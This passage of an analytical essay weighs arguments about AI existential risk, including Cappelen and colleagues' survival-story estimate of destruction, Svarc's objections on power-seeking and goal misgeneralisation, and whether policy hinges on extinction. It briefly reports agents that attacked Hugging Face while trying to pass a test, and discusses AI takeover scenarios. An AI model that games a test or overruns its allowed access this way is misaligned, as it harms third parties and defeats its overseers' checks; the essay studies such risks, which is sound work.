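Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have. That product is 6.25 per cent if each story has a 50 per cent chance of working, 0.01 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance, and about 66 per cent if each has a 10 per cent chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent. They consider the 90 per cent estimate unreasonable because every survival story faces serious difficulties. A worldwide ban, for instance, has to hold for thousands of years even though every country would gain by breaking it.

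Asking for survival stories is a fair way to test someone's confidence. Anyone who says the risk is practically zero must believe that at least one of the four stories is nearly certain to work, or that several are very likely to, and should be able to say which. Asking for them is a less fair way to estimate the risk, because the estimate can depend on how many stories are listed. Someone who has no idea about any of them might give each a 50 per cent chance, which would make the chance of destruction 25 per cent with two stories and 0.4 per cent with eight. Sceptics can exploit the same effect by splitting the path to disaster into many steps and multiplying their probabilities to get a low number.

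The method also estimates the probability of destruction, which is broader than extinction. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if its population falls drastically over thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They say that their terminology makes no substantive difference to their arguments, except that a stricter notion of doom has a lower probability. That exception matters here because extinction is a stricter notion. If a quarter of the destructive outcomes were extinctions, a 6.25 per cent probability of destruction would mean about a 1.6 per cent probability of extinction. Their period of a few thousand years also makes the result hard to compare with forecasts for 2100.

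*Defending Alignment*, Svarc's published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, argues that the third story is stronger than they suggest. They expect AI to come into conflict with humans because developers will build systems that favour some people over others. Svarc answers that nation states already plan far ahead, favour their own citizens and fight wars, but those facts alone don't show that states will destroy humanity. A convincing argument that they will would, in Svarc's view, need a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons, and some account of the people in charge of them.

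Svarc makes a similar objection to the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he doesn't have to keep pursuing more of both regardless of the consequences. The argument works only if destructive power-seeking is the best way to achieve a wide range of goals an AI might plausibly have, given everything the AI cares about. That claim is much stronger, and Cappelen and colleagues don't defend it.

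Svarc also examines their evidence that learned goals can go wrong in new situations. Some of it comes from experiments that researchers designed to produce the problem. In one of these, the unwanted goal merely led a model to ask an unnecessary question before doing a sum. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are better evidence now, though their goal was only to pass a test.

The lack of a detailed mechanism is a persuasive objection to the claim that extinction is likely. It is a weaker objection to the actual position of Cappelen and colleagues, who need only deny that alignment is close to certain, because it hardly justifies being 90 per cent sure that AI won't destroy humanity.

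### Whether policy depends on extinction

Many precautions make sense without the extinction claim. Regulators ground aircraft fleets over faults that threaten far fewer people. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years is "intolerable" and would normally require safety measures.

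Redwood Research thinks literal extinction is unlikely even after an AI takeover. It says that raising that probability from 10 to 90 per cent probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much, because the takeover would be disastrous anyway. Similarly, superforecasters in the forecasting tournament put extinction from AI well below 1 per cent, but gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

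With the invented numbers, a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe from the three substitutes means an expected loss of 200 million lives, if each catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of the world's eight billion people. A 0.3 per cent chance of extinction adds only 24 million. For people who care mainly about those now alive, the recoverable disasters are therefore the bigger problem.

The ranking changes if future generations count. If extinction would also prevent 800 billion people from ever living, the same 0.3 per cent chance carries an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives, twelve times the expected loss from the catastrophes. Permanent disempowerment might matter nearly as much on this view if it ruined those future lives, but a disaster from which humanity recovers would matter far less. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give people who may never exist, and Sienicki and Sienicki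 note that multiplying probability by loss doesn't settle what humanity's future is worth.

Policies that are unusual or demand large sacrifices depend more on the extinction conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody halts the research, and ten years later a stronger system destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers should think about how to use accidents to build support for a ban, and that this strategy may favour making companies liable for accidents over licensing their products in advance. They don't advocate letting any particular accident happen. Still, a policy that may prevent fewer accidents is hard to justify unless the final disaster would be vastly worse than the earlier accidents and impossible to repair.

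A worldwide halt also needs a strong justification, because it would delay medical and economic benefits for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents such a halt as necessary to avoid extinction. It cites a 2023 statement by hundreds of prominent people that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also cites Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation, but neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction. A halt might still be justified if these broader outcomes are also unacceptable. Its supporters would then have to show that preventing them is worth the delay, even though humanity could recover from some of them.

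In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find that both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely, and propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That would make it harder to switch from one outcome to another unnoticed, but it would leave permanent disempowerment without a name that conveys how bad it could be. They also examine the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts governments from the harm AI does now, for example by feeding hype and investment. They reply that the success of ChatGPT explains the surge in investment more simply, and that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.
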